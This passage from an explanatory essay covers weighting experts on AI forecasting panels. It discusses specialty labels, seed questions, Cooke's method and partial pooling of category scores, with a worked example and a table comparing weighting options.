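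These results are less damaging to separate panels than they seem, because Burgman and colleagues' participants were ranking people within one subject. They suggest that a panel can't tell its best chip analyst from its second best by reputation, but not that it would confuse a chip analyst with an economist. A specialty label only has to identify what someone knows about, and the seed questions can then test how well they use that knowledge.

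Even so, labels are hard to assign. Beshearse and colleagues asked applicants to rate their interest, knowledge and experience for each of 33 pathogens as high, medium, low or none. The applicants interpreted the words differently. Some chose "high" for pathogens they had once worked on extensively but not recently, and a few later declined to answer questions about pathogens the organisers had assigned them. The organisers had to read every CV and adjust the ratings before using a matching algorithm to fill the panels. Nane and colleagues defined their scale more clearly, with 1 meaning no direct experience and 5 meaning that the hazard was the main focus of the expert's work.

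An AI panel could use a similar scale and ask about recent, concrete work, such as whether someone has estimated a data centre's capacity in the past year. There is some reason to trust people who say a question is outside their field, because in the study of published findings, the more accurate forecasters were more likely to say so.

Organisers should settle the labels before they see any forecasts. In WHO's newer study, the review committees checked for implausible estimates, asked experts with outlying answers to explain or revise them, and advised on whether to exclude anyone for lack of expertise. That is reasonable where the biology is well understood, but on an AI panel it could easily remove the one person who correctly predicts a surprising development.

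If organisers ask everyone the seed questions in every category, they don't have to decide beforehand which subjects each specialist knows. If an economist is good at compute questions, for example, the scores will show it.

### Choosing how to set the weights

Scoring each specialty only on its own seeds is risky unless each specialty also answers only its own targets. In the invented panel, the insider would score 0.84 on benchmarks, the analyst 0.84 on compute and the economist 0.84 on prices. If the organisers used these scores to weight all three experts' answers to a chip target, each expert would get a third of the weight, and the analyst would get no extra weight for knowing about chips. A specialty with easy seeds would also gain an unfair advantage.

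Fully separate panels avoid this, but they need many more people. Pires and colleagues required at least four experts for each hazard and region, and merged neighbouring regions when they had fewer. Three AI panels of that size would need twelve people, and a panel of four allows little variety of opinion. Specialists on a panel may also share a blind spot, as Wall Street's analysts did about data-centre spending.

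Category weights within one panel keep the outsiders' forecasts but give them less influence. Their weakness is the luck in small seed sets. Statisticians often deal with this kind of problem by partial pooling, which here means pulling each category score towards the expert's overall score:

pooled score = w × category score + (1 − w) × overall score, where w = n / (n + k).

Here n is the number of seeds in the category, and k is the number of seeds at which the category score and the overall score count equally. The result stays close to the overall score when n is small and moves toward the category score as n grows.

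Take four seeds per category and assume that k is also 4, so that w is one half. The overall score of 0.18 came from twelve seeds, so it isn't comparable with a score from four. Cooke's adjustment for sets of different sizes turns it into 0.66. The calculation for a target in the specialist's own field is then

specialist: 0.5 × 0.84 + 0.5 × 0.66 = 0.75

each outsider: 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.66 = 0.455

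specialist's share: 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.455 + 0.455) = 45 percent.

That is a compromise between the 33 percent from a common score and the 62 percent from category scores alone. The right k depends on how much skill varies between categories compared with the luck in a single answer. Nobody has measured this ratio for AI experts, so the 4 is a guess. If skill is mostly general, k should be large, and with k at 20 the specialist would get only 37 percent. Averaging scores is also only a rough form of partial pooling, which none of the elicitations described here used.

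The table shows how much weight the specialist gets on a target in their own field under each option.

| Option | 4 seeds per category | 10 seeds per category | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 33% | 33% | Ignores differences in skill |
| One common set, one score | 33% | 33% | Hides who knows what |
| Partial pooling, k = 4 | 45% | 75% | Someone has to choose k |
| Category weights | 62% | 95% | Depends heavily on luck in small sets |
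| Separate panels | 100% | 100% | Needs several experts in every field |

Item weights, which reduce an expert's influence on any question where they give a wide range, can also shift some weight to the specialist without separate scores. If both outsiders gave ranges wide enough to halve their information scores on a target, the specialist's share would rise from 33 to 50 percent with a common seed set. But this depends on outsiders knowing when to widen their ranges, and these two don't, so their ranges miss the true value half the time. Cooke mentions anecdotal evidence that item weights work better when experts have had more training.

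Most AI panels should probably ask everyone the same balanced seeds, label each seed by category and partially pool the scores across categories. This takes little more work than a common set and doesn't require labelling panellists by specialty. With about ten seeds in each category, organisers can reasonably rely mainly on the category scores. With only two or three, they would do better to use the overall score or equal weights, as Hemming and colleagues advise for panels without relevant seeds. Hanea and Nane also favour equal weights when everyone on the panel is very badly calibrated, since the least bad expert could otherwise get all the weight. That could well happen in a category where the panel has no specialist.

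Organisers with ten seeds per category can also test whether separate scoring helps. They could set aside three seeds in each category, calculate common, pooled and category weights from the rest, and compare the resulting forecasts on the nine held back. Nine questions would be too few to give a firm answer for one panel, but if several panels published their answers with each seed labelled by category, researchers could combine the results and estimate k instead of guessing it.
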